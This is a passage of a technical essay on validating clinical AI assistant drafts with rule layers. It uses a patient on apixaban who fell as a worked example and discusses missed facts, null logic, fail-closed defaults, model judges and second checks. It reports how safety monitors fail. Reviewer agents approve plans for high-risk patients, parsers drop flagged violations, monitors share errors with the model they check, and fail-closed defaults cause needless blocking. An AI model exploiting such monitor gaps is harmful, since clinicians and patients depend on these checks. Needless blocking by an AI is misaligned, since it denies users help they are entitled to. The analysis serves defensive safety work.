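| Spread evenly | 86 of 100 | 14 |
| Concentrated where extraction fails | 14 of 100 | 86 |

The extractor, the rules and the overall quality of the drafts are the same in both rows. The 60% is invented, but there are good reasons to expect unsafe drafts to be more common among the patients the extractor misses. The assistant and the extractor may be the same model, and they may read the same selection of notes. An assistant that never received the nurse's note would be expected to suggest paracetamol. A clinic that multiplies its extractor's average miss rate by its average rate of unsafe drafts therefore gets the upper row's result, whichever row it is in. To tell which row applies, it has to examine the drafts for missed patients separately.

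### "Any of" triggers and invented exclusions

Missed facts are less likely to block a trigger that needs only one of several, as with the risk factors in NICE's referral list. A patient who takes apixaban and has vomited since the injury qualifies on either fact. An extractor with 95% recall on each fact misses both only 0.25% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

This helps only patients with more than one risk factor, and the constructed patient has only one, the anticoagulant. The rule also requires a head injury, so if the fall is missing, the rule does not fire, however many risk factors the extractor finds.

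Long lists also produce more false alarms. If a list has ten factors and the extractor wrongly returns each one for 1% of the patients who lack it, about 9.6% of patients with none of the factors will appear to have at least one.

The rule also misses eligible patients when the extractor reports exclusions they don't have. Suppose the three-fact rule has two exclusions, and the extractor wrongly marks each as present for 2% of patients. The share of eligible patients for whom the rule fires drops from 85.7% to 82.3%, so the number missed per 1,000 rises from 143 to 177.

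Those 34 extra patients are much easier to find than the other 143. Their stored records show that the trigger held and an exclusion stopped the rule, so a reviewer can list every such case and check the exclusion against the notes. The other 143, whose triggers were missed, have records that look the same as those of patients to whom the rule doesn't apply. If the clinic handles 50,000 messages, the 143 are among more than 49,000 for which the rule didn't fire.

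### A register of lost facts

So far, only the extractor has lost facts, but E covers every step before a decision, and ordinary code can lose them too. The supplement to a 2026 preprint on a pipeline that drafts care plans for pharmacists gives detailed examples. It lists 31 failures and reports 81 runs on four synthetic patients.

Six language-model agents prepare the patient's data, retrieve evidence, write the care plan, audit it against regulatory rules, challenge it as an adversarial reviewer and coordinate these steps. Code between the agents parses each agent's output and routes it to the next step. The pharmacist receives the plan with a red, yellow or green urgency label.

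In one failure, the auditing agent correctly flagged several violations in a draft. Some concerned tone, because the system is supposed to suggest changes to a pharmacist, not give orders such as "hold digoxin". The parser recognised only one type of violation and passed on an incomplete list. The router, which is code that sends faulty drafts back for revision, let the draft through because the list contained too little to stop it, so the pharmacist received a non-compliant draft unrevised. The lost violations concerned wording, so the clinical danger was probably small, but such a parser could lose a drug interaction in the same way.

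The developer added a scanner for imperative verbs, changed how the router classifies violations and built a backstop. The backstop bypasses the parser by using the auditor's overall judgement of compliance, which reaches it separately from the list. If the router is about to proceed with a non-compliant draft, the backstop orders a revision. It never activated in the 81 runs because the other fixes caught the violations earlier.

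The second failure involved a patient much like the constructed one, who was on an anticoagulant and had a history of falls and neurological symptoms. In some runs the planning agent omitted bleeding inside the skull from its list of possible diagnoses. Here the agent had received the facts but failed to use them, so a rule could help. The new check looks for an anticoagulant, a neurological symptom and a sign of a fall. If it finds all three, the final text must contain "intracranial", "ICH" (for intracranial haemorrhage), "subdural" or "hemorrhage". All later runs on that patient passed.

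The symptoms listed for this check are drowsiness, disturbed gait, altered mental status, confusion, lethargy and dizziness. Headache isn't among them, so with this list the check would not fire for the constructed patient even if it received every fact. The word search is also easy to satisfy, because even a draft that dismissed a hemorrhage would contain the right word.

*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) classifies failed consultations by whether the system failed before or after it acquired the relevant fact. Counting the two separately is useful because rules can correct many of the later failures, while the earlier ones require better inputs.

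The third failure was in the urgency label, which at first depended only on the adversarial reviewer. If the reviewer agreed with the plan, the label was green. But the reviewer was judging the plan, so it had nothing to object to when a very sick patient had a good one. When the planning agent's drafts improved, the reviewer agreed with them, and a high-risk patient whose test results were badly out of date got a green label. For another patient, who had a toxic level of the heart drug digoxin, low potassium, a slow heartbeat and disturbed vision, the reviewer agreed in 6 of 16 runs.

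To address this, the developer added urgency floors, which code computes from the patient's record without reading any agent's output. For a patient on digoxin or warfarin, a blood test above the safe limit together with symptoms of toxicity forces a red label, regardless of the reviewer's assessment. A single worrying finding forces at least yellow. The supplement is inconsistent about whether red also requires an interacting drug, which would change the label for some patients with a toxic level and symptoms. The floors don't cover apixaban.

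Several other entries describe facts that one part of the system had and another part never received:

| Fact | How it got lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social history | The reviewer's summary code did not recognise that category of data | The reviewer got "N/A" while the planning agent had the history |
| Patient's age | Code calculated it, but no agent used the result | A model gave 85 in one run and 86 in another |
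| Age of the test results | Code calculated it, but no urgency rule used it | For one patient, the coded rules alone gave green, while the full system gave red |

The last failure was still open when the supplement's data ended. The full system gave red only because the reviewer happened to object.

*MDIA* reports a similar accident. Its developers added a safety reviewer after the intake step, but the reviewer's output replaced the case dossier meant for later steps. Those steps lost facts they needed, and results got worse. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* warns more generally that later steps may treat an early error as a valid premise. It recommends that a process stop with an explicit failure when a missing or contradictory result cannot be repaired automatically.

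According to the supplement, 11 of the pharmacist pipeline's 29 coded gates work independently of what the agents write, and the other 18 depend on it. The supplement compares this arrangement with ASTM F3269-21, an aviation standard under which a safety monitor must not share causes of failure with the system it monitors. The comparison is apt because shared causes concentrate unsafe drafts among the missed patients in the arithmetic above. But the 11 independent gates still depend on the patient record, so they could find a coded diagnosis that every agent had ignored but not a fall that nobody had entered.

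The register can't show how common these failures are. It covers four synthetic patients. The developer built most of the gates after seeing a failure and then tested them on the same patients, so the clean final results show that the gates fix known problems in known cases.

### Crisis warnings in a consumer product

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, can show a crisis message when a user writes about suicide. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product with 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

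The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it handled classic ones such as stroke correctly. Its crisis messages appeared unpredictably, and were less common when the user described a specific method of suicide than when they did not. A specific method usually means more immediate danger, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk".

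Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that the message appeared in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The figure is second-hand, from an app's website, but the total of 14 fits the study's supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which includes seven situations with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product from outside, so their results don't show why a warning failed to appear. The system may have lost a fact, but losing only the method would not explain the pattern. Whatever triggers the warning could not then distinguish messages with a method from those without, and the warning should appear about equally often for both. The system might instead have missed the suicidal thoughts in the more explicit messages. OpenAI might also have set a poor threshold or deliberately handled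 explicit messages differently, and with so few cases, chance could account for part of the difference. Telling these explanations apart would require the product's internal records.

In the same study, recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly toward less urgent care, when the case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A line such as "my daughter says it's nothing" in the constructed patient's message could push the assistant toward the paracetamol reply. It might also lead an extractor to leave out the fall as unimportant. The draft and the extraction would then fail together, which bears on the arithmetic above.

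### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models will reduce the number of missed triggers. If recall on each of the three facts a rule needs rose from 95% to 99.9%, the rule would miss 3 patients in 1,000 instead of 143. Better models should also write fewer unsafe drafts, so the two improvements would multiply. Commenting on the ChatGPT Health study in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects models to keep improving but regards their performance in real-world triage as the decisive test.

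Fairly recent models still overlook information in the text. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 44 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 and Grok 4.1 in 34. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT did so in 48 of 60, Gemini in 42 and Doubao in 34.

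Both studies scored advice, and a model might do better if prompted to extract one fact at a time. Still, the 95% used in the arithmetic looks reasonable compared with these results. If each breathing case had three independent warning signs, ChatGPT-5.5's 88% would correspond to about 96% per sign.

Error rates can be much lower on narrow tasks. One hybrid system reviewed by Gorenshtein and colleagues, built by Liu and colleagues, restricted what the model could do and misclassified emergencies in only 1 of 1,020 messages. That is encouraging, but the figure counts all messages. If only ten of them were emergencies, one miss would be a tenth of the emergencies.

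Some losses don't depend on the model's ability. Suppose 3% of falls appear only in notes that the system never sends to the model, and another 2% are unrecorded because the patient told nobody. Then even a model that read perfectly would find only 95% of the falls. A more capable model could find some of the rest by searching further or asking the patient, "Have you fallen or hit your head recently?", but only if the system's designers allowed it. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a study of rule-based supervision of clinical models, makes the same general point in its title.

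In the pharmacist pipeline, a stronger model would not have fixed the parser that dropped violations, and it would not have connected the unused age calculation either. It could have made the urgency failure more frequent, because the green label appeared when the planning agent started writing better plans.

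## Choosing what happens when a fact is missing or uncertain

When the extractor misses a trigger, it usually passes the validator an ordinary "no", and no rule can detect the error. Sometimes the extractor instead reports that it could not establish a value, and the clinic can decide in advance what the validator should do in that case.

For the constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache), the fact that matters is "fell in the past 7 days". If the extractor doesn't return "yes", there are four possible reasons:

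| Status | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False | A note from this morning reads "no falls this week" | Nothing; the rules can use the value |
| Not documented | The extractor read every note, and none mentions a fall | Asking the patient |
| Contradictory | The nurse recorded a slip, but the patient writes "I haven't fallen" | Showing both entries to a clinician |
| Extraction failed | The notes did not load, or the parser rejected the model's output | Running the extraction again |

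Only "false" is a finding about the patient. The other three each need a different remedy, so the extractor should pass on the reason along with the value. If the notes server was down for a minute, running the extraction again may be enough, but if nobody recorded the fall, someone needs to ask the patient.

### Missing values in Clinical Quality Language

CQL uses the value null for anything unknown or missing. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* specifies that most comparisons with null give null. For example, if a fall has no date, the answer to "was it within seven days?" is null. The logic therefore has three values (true, false and null), as in many databases, according to the glossary in HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification*.

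HL7's *Appendix B* defines how null combines with true and false. "And" gives false if either side is false, true if both are true, and null otherwise. "Or" gives true if either side is true, false if both are false, and null otherwise. "Not" applied to null gives null.

| Takes an anticoagulant | Fell in the past 7 days | Both ("and") | Either ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Null | Null | True |
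| False | Null | False | Null |
| Null | Null | Null | Null |

The "and" column shows when the referral rule needs a missing fact. If a patient takes no anticoagulant, the trigger is false whether or not they fell, so nobody needs to find out about the fall. For the constructed patient, the trigger is null, so someone does need to find out.

CQL also has an "implies" operator, which suits rules about a draft reply. The referral rule becomes "the trigger implies that the draft sends the patient to hospital". If the trigger is null and the draft already sends the patient to hospital, the result is true, so the missing fact doesn't matter. If the trigger is null with the paracetamol draft, the result is null.

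Exclusions need careful wording because a missing fact can stop the whole rule from firing. The referral rule does not apply if "the record states that the head was not hit". If the record lacks this information, that statement is false, so the referral rule still applies. A programmer might shorten the exclusion to "the head was not hit", which is null when the information is missing. Negating null also gives null, so the whole rule returns null instead of firing.

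A null can also disappear before it reaches the rule. The CQL definition of a recent fall given earlier uses "exists" to test whether the record contains any falls dated within the window. Suppose the nurse entered the fall but left the date blank. The date comparison then returns null. According to HL7's *Language Semantics*, a "where" clause keeps an entry only if its condition is true, so the undated fall is dropped and the list is empty. "Exists" therefore gives the validator false rather than null, just as it would if the record had no entry about falls.

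To preserve the gap, the definition has to produce null explicitly:

```
define "Fell in the past 7 days":
  if "Record shows a fall in the past 7 days" then true
  else if "Record states no fall in the past 7 days" then false
  else null
```

HL7's *CQL Tests* gives the expected result for all 39 combinations of true, false and null under the five logical operators, so a team can check that its engine follows the standard. The tests do not cover a team's own definitions, which need test patients with blank dates and silent records. (Version 1.5.3 of the language is current enough to build on: HL7's *V2.0 Change Log* records its reaffirmation as an American national standard in September 2026.)

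Null does not distinguish a record that lacks a fact from one that contains conflicting evidence, which is why VerClin uses a separate fourth value for conflicts. Null also does not settle whether the system should escalate or pass an output. If the validator's code reads "if the rule fires, escalate; otherwise, pass", a null result passes, although nobody at the clinic decided that missing facts should be handled that way.

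### Four policies for one missing fact

When a fact is unknown, a clinic can have the system treat it as harmless (fail-open), assume the more dangerous value (fail-closed), refuse to answer, or ask someone. CDR-Agent was fail-open because it filled in missing variables with values that did not call for a scan.

Suppose the nurse's notes fail to load for both the constructed patient and the twin, who takes the same drug and has the same headache but never fell. The extractor records the fall as unknown for both.

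| Policy | Constructed patient | Twin who never fell |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Gets the paracetamol reply, and any bleeding goes unnoticed | Gets the paracetamol reply |
| Fail-closed | Goes to a clinician with advice to attend hospital | Goes to a clinician with the same advice, needlessly |
| Refuse | Gets no advice until someone steps in | Gets no advice until someone steps in |
| Ask | Reports the fall and goes to hospital | Reports no fall and gets the paracetamol reply |

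Asking is the only policy that treats the two differently, because it gives the validator new information. A patient with bleeding inside the skull may become drowsy or confused before answering, so the question needs a deadline, after which the system should fail closed. Someone who slipped in the bathroom may not think of it as a fall, so "Have you slipped, fallen or knocked your head this week?" is better than "Have you had a fall?"

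A clinic can avoid many questions by running the rules twice, once with the fall set to "yes" and once with it set to "no". If the verdict and advice are the same both times, the missing fact makes no difference. This sometimes resolves cases that CQL leaves open. Suppose one rule sends patients to hospital if they fell, and another sends them if they did not fall but have a sudden, severe headache. If a patient has such a headache and the clinic doesn't know whether they fell, both rules return null, and combining them with "or" also returns null. Yet the patient should go to hospital either way. Each further unknown fact doubles the number of runs, but this is manageable when only a few facts are missing.

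A fail-closed system needs a default for each fact in each rule, because the dangerous value of a fact can differ between rules. For "takes an anticoagulant", the dangerous value is "yes" in the referral rule but "no" in a rule for finding patients with an irregular heartbeat who lack protection against stroke. A single default for the whole system would make one of these rules fail open. For exclusions, the cautious value is usually the one that keeps the rule active, so an unknown for "assessed for bleeding since the fall" should count as "no".

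I expect most clinics will need to combine approaches, asking about falls when the patient can reply quickly, failing closed when the patient cannot, and failing open for facts that affect only minor advice.

### A confident "no" defeats all four

These policies all depend on the extractor marking missing or uncertain facts as unknown. If it overlooks the nurse's note and returns "fell in the past 7 days: no", no value is marked unknown, so fail-closed has nothing to replace and nothing triggers a refusal or a question. The constructed patient then gets the paracetamol reply under all four policies.

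Suppose an extractor misses 100 falls, recording 60 as "not documented" and 40 as "no". A policy for missing facts can recover at most the 60 recorded as "not documented". The prompt affects this split. In Murin's comparison of prompts, most disagreements were between these two values.

A clinic can require a supporting quotation for "no", as it does for "yes", and have code change any unsupported "no" to "not documented". But notes rarely state that a patient has not fallen, so fall status would be unknown for almost every patient, and a fail-closed validator would escalate nearly every headache in someone on an anticoagulant.

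Whether a missing fact should count as "no" depends on the fact. A surgeon's admission note would almost certainly mention an amputated leg, but it could easily omit a slip in the bathroom. SatIR, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, has a policy for each medical concept on how to treat its absence from a note. Stanford's *Failure Case Analysis* lists mistakes in these policies as one of the system's types of error. A patient could wrongly lose a place in a trial because their note did not mention a condition, and changing the policy for that condition would fix the error. A rule layer could similarly list the few facts whose omission from a note is good evidence of absence.

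### Refusing to answer

Refusal works best when a clinician is present and will decide anyway. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) is designed for such a setting, the choice of an antibiotic before laboratory results are available. The system either recommends a class of antibiotic or explicitly abstains. One set of rules identifies antibiotics that might be suitable, and a separate set determines whether the system may recommend any of them.

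The framework distinguishes five grounds for abstention. For the constructed patient, they might look like this:

| Ground | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The nurse's notes did not load |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The patient takes a trial drug whose effect on bleeding is uncertain |
| Conflicting signals | The drug list includes apixaban, but a letter states that the patient has stopped it |
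| Explicit exclusion | The patient is under 16, and the rules cover only older people |
| Conservative ambiguity | The patient "bumped something" at some point last week |

These labels make an abstention much more useful to the recipient. Many abstentions for missing inputs suggest a fault in the data feed, while many for conflicting signals suggest that drug lists are out of date.

The evaluation uses synthetic cases, each with a predefined correct behaviour, and abstaining counts as correct when the rules call for it. This is a sensible test of whether the code follows its specification. However, a system that always abstained would never recommend a wrong antibiotic, so Gárate and colleagues also measure coverage, which is how often the system makes a recommendation. They do not treat higher coverage as better, and the evaluation does not measure whether patients benefit. Abstaining is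 riskier in a clinic's message system than in a hospital ward, because a patient with a headache may just wait.

AnemiaCare HD applies a strict version of this policy to anaemia in people on haemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys have failed. These patients often need iron and a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*. It requires six values before it recommends a dose:

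- haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood
- its rate of change
- whether it is rising or falling
- transferrin saturation, a measure of available iron
- ferritin, a measure of stored iron
- the current weekly dose of the stimulating drug

If a value is missing, outside a set range or inconsistent with the others, the system returns a request for clarification or a clinician's review. The recommendations matched the hospital's protocol in 96 of 300 simulated cases with a loosely worded prompt, and in all of another 300 with a prompt containing detailed dosing rules and safety checks.

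Despite the word "deterministic", AnemiaCare HD is a GPT-based model with the protocol in its prompt, not rule code. Even the check that all six values are complete is done by the model. It runs at temperature zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word each time. This reduces variation between runs, but a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional rule engine could apply the same rules, but they prefer a language model because it can explain its recommendations and converse with clinicians. A safer design would use code to check the inputs and calculate the dose, and use the model only for the explanation.

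The perfect score is also limited evidence. The cases came from the protocol in the prompt, and there are no separate results for cases with missing values, so the score does not show how reliably the model refuses when values are missing. Even with no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate on similar cases could be about 1%.

Even when every fact is present, the rules may not cover the case. The published iron rules cover a transferrin saturation below 20% with ferritin below 200 ng/mL, and a saturation of 20–29% with ferritin between 200 and 800 ng/mL. They have no entry for a saturation of 18% with ferritin of 300 ng/mL. A validator should treat such a case as unresolved.

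A range check also cannot detect a plausible wrong value. Suppose a patient's saturation is 18% and their ferritin is 1,500, but someone enters the ferritin as 150. Both ferritin values are within the permitted range of 50 to 2,000. Under the protocol, iron should be stopped at 1,500, but a patient at 150 should get five doses of 200 mg.

### A fail-closed layer for mental-health chatbots

The mental-health rule layer that Lyu and colleagues built is fail-closed, and they measured what this costs. The two clinicians who worked on it finalised four checks:

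| Check | When it fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message reaches crisis severity or concerns self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Block |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | Add a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Block |
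| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Block |

If several checks fire, a block overrides a referral line. Severity is "crisis" if the message indicates harm to oneself or others, shows acute distress, mentions lethal means, or includes a question about quantities of medication. Otherwise, severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how much the person's symptoms impair daily life.

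The checks use sixteen facts, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply, and all but one come from a language model. Before the checks run, code replaces every unknown fact with its more cautious value. An unknown crisis signal counts as present, unknown distress as high, and an unknown context as self-harm. An unknown referral in the reply counts as absent. Unknown distress alone is therefore enough to add a referral line to a reply that lacks one.

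Lyu and colleagues used a solver to prove seven properties of the rules. Five concern severity; for example, it reaches "crisis" exactly when one of the four signals is present. Another specifies when the crisis-resource check fires, and the last confirms that disordered eating alone, below crisis severity, never triggers that check. Several of these properties follow almost directly from the definitions, so the proofs are most useful for catching mistakes when someone edits a rule. The proofs apply to the facts after code has filled the gaps, so they cannot show whether the cautious values were right.

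### The rule layer and the model judge

Lyu and colleagues' model judge, which had the rules in its prompt, reached the same outcome as the executable rule layer in only 104 of 294 conversations (35.4%). The judge gave identical outcomes in three repeated runs, so random variation does not explain the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement arose because the judge asked for a crisis resource in replies that already had one. Correcting all of these errors, and combining the judge's answers with the same code as the layer, raised agreement to only 41.5%. The judge also seems to have applied the non-reinforcement check too freely. It triggered that check 106 times, and 19 of 20 randomly sampled replies contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation of the behaviour.

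But the judge raised fewer false crisis alarms than the layer (23 against 39), and each missed 2 of the 13 real violations. Among 50 conversations sampled as plainly harmless, the judge blocked 4 replies and the layer blocked 22.

The layer's cautious default for unknown facts explains very few of its false alarms. When Lyu and colleagues recalculated the results with unknown facts treated as harmless, only 2 of the 294 outcomes changed. So at least 37 of the 39 false crisis alarms came from facts that the extractor had returned as definite, and a different policy on missing facts would not have prevented them.

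### Separating the rules, the prompt and the default

The default mattered much more in a second test, on 500 prompts from a benchmark of health questions that sound risky but are mostly harmless. Lyu and colleagues scored the same replies before and after they revised the rules and reworded the extraction prompt. One rule change made self-harm a trigger for the crisis-resource check. Blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

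Because the layer stores its facts, Lyu and colleagues could recombine the old and new parts without running the model again:

| Extraction prompt | Rules | Unknown facts treated as | Replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Dangerous | 30 |
| Old | New | Dangerous | 29–31 (one outcome changed) |
| New | Old | Dangerous | 74 |
| New | New | Dangerous | 80 |
| New | New | Harmless | 24 |

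The new rules had almost no effect when run on the old facts and added only 6 blocks when run on the new ones. Most of the increase came from combining the new prompt with the fail-closed default. Without that default, the revised system would have blocked fewer replies than the original did.

The cause was a new prompt that defined acute distress more narrowly. The extractor had returned "no" for some harmless messages under the old prompt, but under the new one it returned "undetermined" for 56 conversations, in a form the parser rejected. Repair code recovered the answers, the default turned "undetermined" into "present", and the layer blocked all 56 replies. Testing the rules alone would not have revealed the problem.

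The revision did reduce false detections. On messages that the clinicians had labelled, the extractor correctly found no crisis signal in 60.5% of irrelevant messages, up from 27.6%. However, it found a signal in 15 of the 18 relevant messages (83.3%), down from 17 (94.4%).

Lyu and colleagues also compared three policies on the 500 conversations, using the new prompt and rules:

| Policy | Reply sent | Reply blocked | Sent to a person |
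|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | 420 | 80 | 0 |
| Fail-open | 476 | 24 | 0 |
| Refuse if any fact is unknown | 56 | 13 | 431 |

Under the fail-closed policy, 364 of the 420 replies went out with an added referral line, 359 of them because distress or impairment was undetermined. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. The extraction prompt did not specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined". Adding a sentence to specify this might have removed most of the referral lines, although Lyu and colleagues did not test it. Refusing whenever anything was unknown would have sent 86.2% of the conversations to a reviewer.

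The fail-closed default began as the developers' choice. They later showed the clinicians how many needless refusals they had measured and offered three options, explaining that maximum caution would remain in place if nobody replied. In August 2026, both clinicians chose to keep the default. Their choice is defensible where a missed crisis could be fatal, but there is no evidence yet that the default catches any crisis the other policies would miss. The 500 prompts cannot provide it because they were built to measure needless refusals. A useful test would need real crises in which the extractor returns "undetermined". Lyu and colleagues do not consider the layer ready for users.

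The default had no effect on the nine facts about the reply, because the extractor never returned any of them as undetermined. Some of its answers were still wrong. In the sample of 20 non-reinforcement verdicts, the judge correctly objected to one reply that gave a numeric target, which the layer had missed because the extractor answered "no" for that fact. Lyu and colleagues expect the same problem when signs of risk are spread over several messages, because an extractor that reads only one of them can return a definite but wrong answer.

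## Catching missed triggers with second checks and tests

The constructed patient takes apixaban, fell two days ago and has a new headache. If the extractor overlooks the nurse's note, it returns a confident "no" for the fall, so no policy on missing facts applies. A second check that reads the record in a different way can contradict that "no". The system then treats the fall as contradictory and can show both answers to a clinician. The second check must bring in new information, because the validator cannot produce this contradiction from the facts it already has. The urgency floors in the pharmacist pipeline provide such a check for a few drugs by reading the patient's record directly.

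### What two checks miss together

In the earlier example, 1,000 patients met all three conditions of a rule, and the extractor lost at least one of the facts for 143 of them. With a second check, the number still missed is

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the second check misses 20% of patients and its misses are unrelated to the extractor's, about 29 of the 143 remain missed. But two programs often misread the same notes. If the second check misses half of the 143, about 71 remain, even if it misses only 20% of all 1,000 patients. Its overall miss rate therefore isn't enough to predict how many of the 143 it will catch.

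Comparing how often the two checks agree doesn't show this either. A standard way to estimate a hidden total, also used to count wild animals, is to multiply the numbers each method finds and divide by the number both find. If the checks are independent, the extractor finds 857 patients, the second check finds 800 and both find 686, so the estimate is about 1,000, the correct total. If the second check still finds 800 but misses half of the 143 patients the extractor missed, both find about 729 and the estimate drops to about 940. Together the checks have found about 929, so the clinic would conclude that they missed about a dozen patients when they missed 71. Somebody has to read a sample of records by hand to get the real figure.

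The second check also adds false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 patients are among 50,000 who sent messages. If the check wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,000, clinicians get 490 false alarms, and the check recovers 114 patients at best, or 72 if the misses overlap. Running the check only for patients with an anticoagulant on their coded drug list would cut the false alarms to 20 if 2,000 of the 49,000 have one listed. However, it would skip patients whose anticoagulant is missing from the list.

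Five kinds of second check are practical for the constructed patient:

| Second check | Losses it catches | Losses it shares with the extractor | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data | A drug or test result that the model overlooked or the parser dropped | Anything nobody entered | A drug still listed after the patient stopped it |
| Search for danger terms | A slip that the model read but left out | A fall described in words not on the search list | "Falls precautions", or the daughter's fall |
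| Second extractor | Wording that only one of the two misreads | Mistakes common to both | A fall that either one wrongly reports |
| Model judge with the original record | Facts that contradict the record, and some omissions | Notes that neither receives | An objection to a correct fact |
| Question to the patient or a clinician | A fall that nobody recorded | A slip that the patient has forgotten or doesn't mention | An old fall reported as recent |

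### Coded data and danger terms

Code that reads the drug list will find apixaban even if the model overlooks it in a letter, provided the list is right. But medication lists often contain errors. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, a randomised trial in six clinics, found that only 9 of 118 patients under usual care had a list that fully matched the history taken by a pharmacist. *Assessing accuracy of an electronic provincial medication repository* (Price, Bowen and colleagues, 2012) compared British Columbia's dispensing record with 1,215 such histories. Only 16% of the profiles were accurate, and warfarin was among the drugs whose entries were inaccurate 80–85% of the time. Warfarin doses change often, so many of those entries may have listed the right drug at the wrong dose, which would not affect the referral rule.

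Over-the-counter drugs are another weak point. In *Accuracy of Electronic Health Record–Documented Aspirin for Primary Prevention in Adult Outpatients*, the record matched patients' own reports of aspirin use in 85.3% of cases.

Coded data are much worse for falls, because staff often code the injury but not the fall that caused it. Taseh, Sasanfar and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes*, studied 791 people who had broken a hip in a fall. Diagnosis codes identified 26% of the falls, while programs trained on the notes identified up to 98%. A slip that only bruised a hip is probably even less likely to be coded.

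Codes can still identify cases that a reading of the notes misses. Qian, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Rule-Based Natural Language Processing Algorithm*, counted falls in the hospital records of 1,000 older people in Hong Kong. They identified 184 hospital stays involving a fall by combining codes with a manual reading of the notes. They identified 108 using codes alone and 165 using the notes alone, so 19 stays were identifiable only from codes. Some of those 19 may not have involved falls, because the code list included general injuries.

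Qian and colleagues also built a text search for falls. It flags a note that contains an expression of falling and either a phrase confirming the fall or no phrase ruling it out. In the test set, it found 28 of 30 notes about falls and wrongly flagged 4 of the 403 other notes. With only 30 notes about falls, the true share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%.

A search tuned to miss nothing can produce many false alarms. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier program for Japanese notes that found every fall but had a precision of 6.2%, or about 15 false alarms for each real fall. Phrases such as "fall precaution" and "falling asleep" cause the same problem in English notes.

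In the constructed patient's note, "slipped" describes the patient's accident and "fall" refers only to the daughter. A search for "fall" would flag the note for the wrong reason, and a filter for relatives would then remove the flag. The search list therefore also needs "slipped", "tripped" and "found on floor". The search should cover every note in the period, not only those sent to the extractor. If the nurse's notes were left out of that set, the search and the extractor would miss the same falls.

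### A second model

A second extractor helps most when it works differently from the first. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) combined four language-model setups with two smaller models trained to classify radiology reports, to decide which unexpected findings needed follow-up. A majority vote of the six scored a macro-F1 (an F1 score averaged over the categories) of 0.902, higher than any of them alone. The paper notes that voting takes more computing, gives slower answers and makes decisions harder to explain.

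Different general-purpose language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing both extractors with better models could therefore reduce each one's misses but make the remaining misses more similar.

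These figures don't transfer directly to reading a nurse's note. A yes-or-no fact has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The clinic needs to know how often the second extractor misses a fall that the first missed, and it can measure this only on its own notes.

How the system combines the extractors' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test on legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky. Nobody can tell which model to believe on a legal exam. The choice is easier in a rule layer because a "yes" from any extractor can be treated as a reason to look again, whereas a majority vote could discard the only "yes" that caught a missed trigger.

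Adding extractors also increases false alarms. Two extractors that each wrongly report a fall for 1% of patients would together wrongly flag up to 2%, and fifteen with independent errors would flag about 14%. Most clinics would probably do better with one language model and one text search than with several language models.

A model judge instead compares the extracted facts with the original record. Asking it whether anything is missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations, with the transcript as the original record. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one, and counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. Across eight designs, the judges scored 79–94% when the error was something added or altered,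 but only 50–63% when it was an omission.

When given a single note without its paired version, the best design that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and automatically optimising the prompt did not make the design usable. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to.

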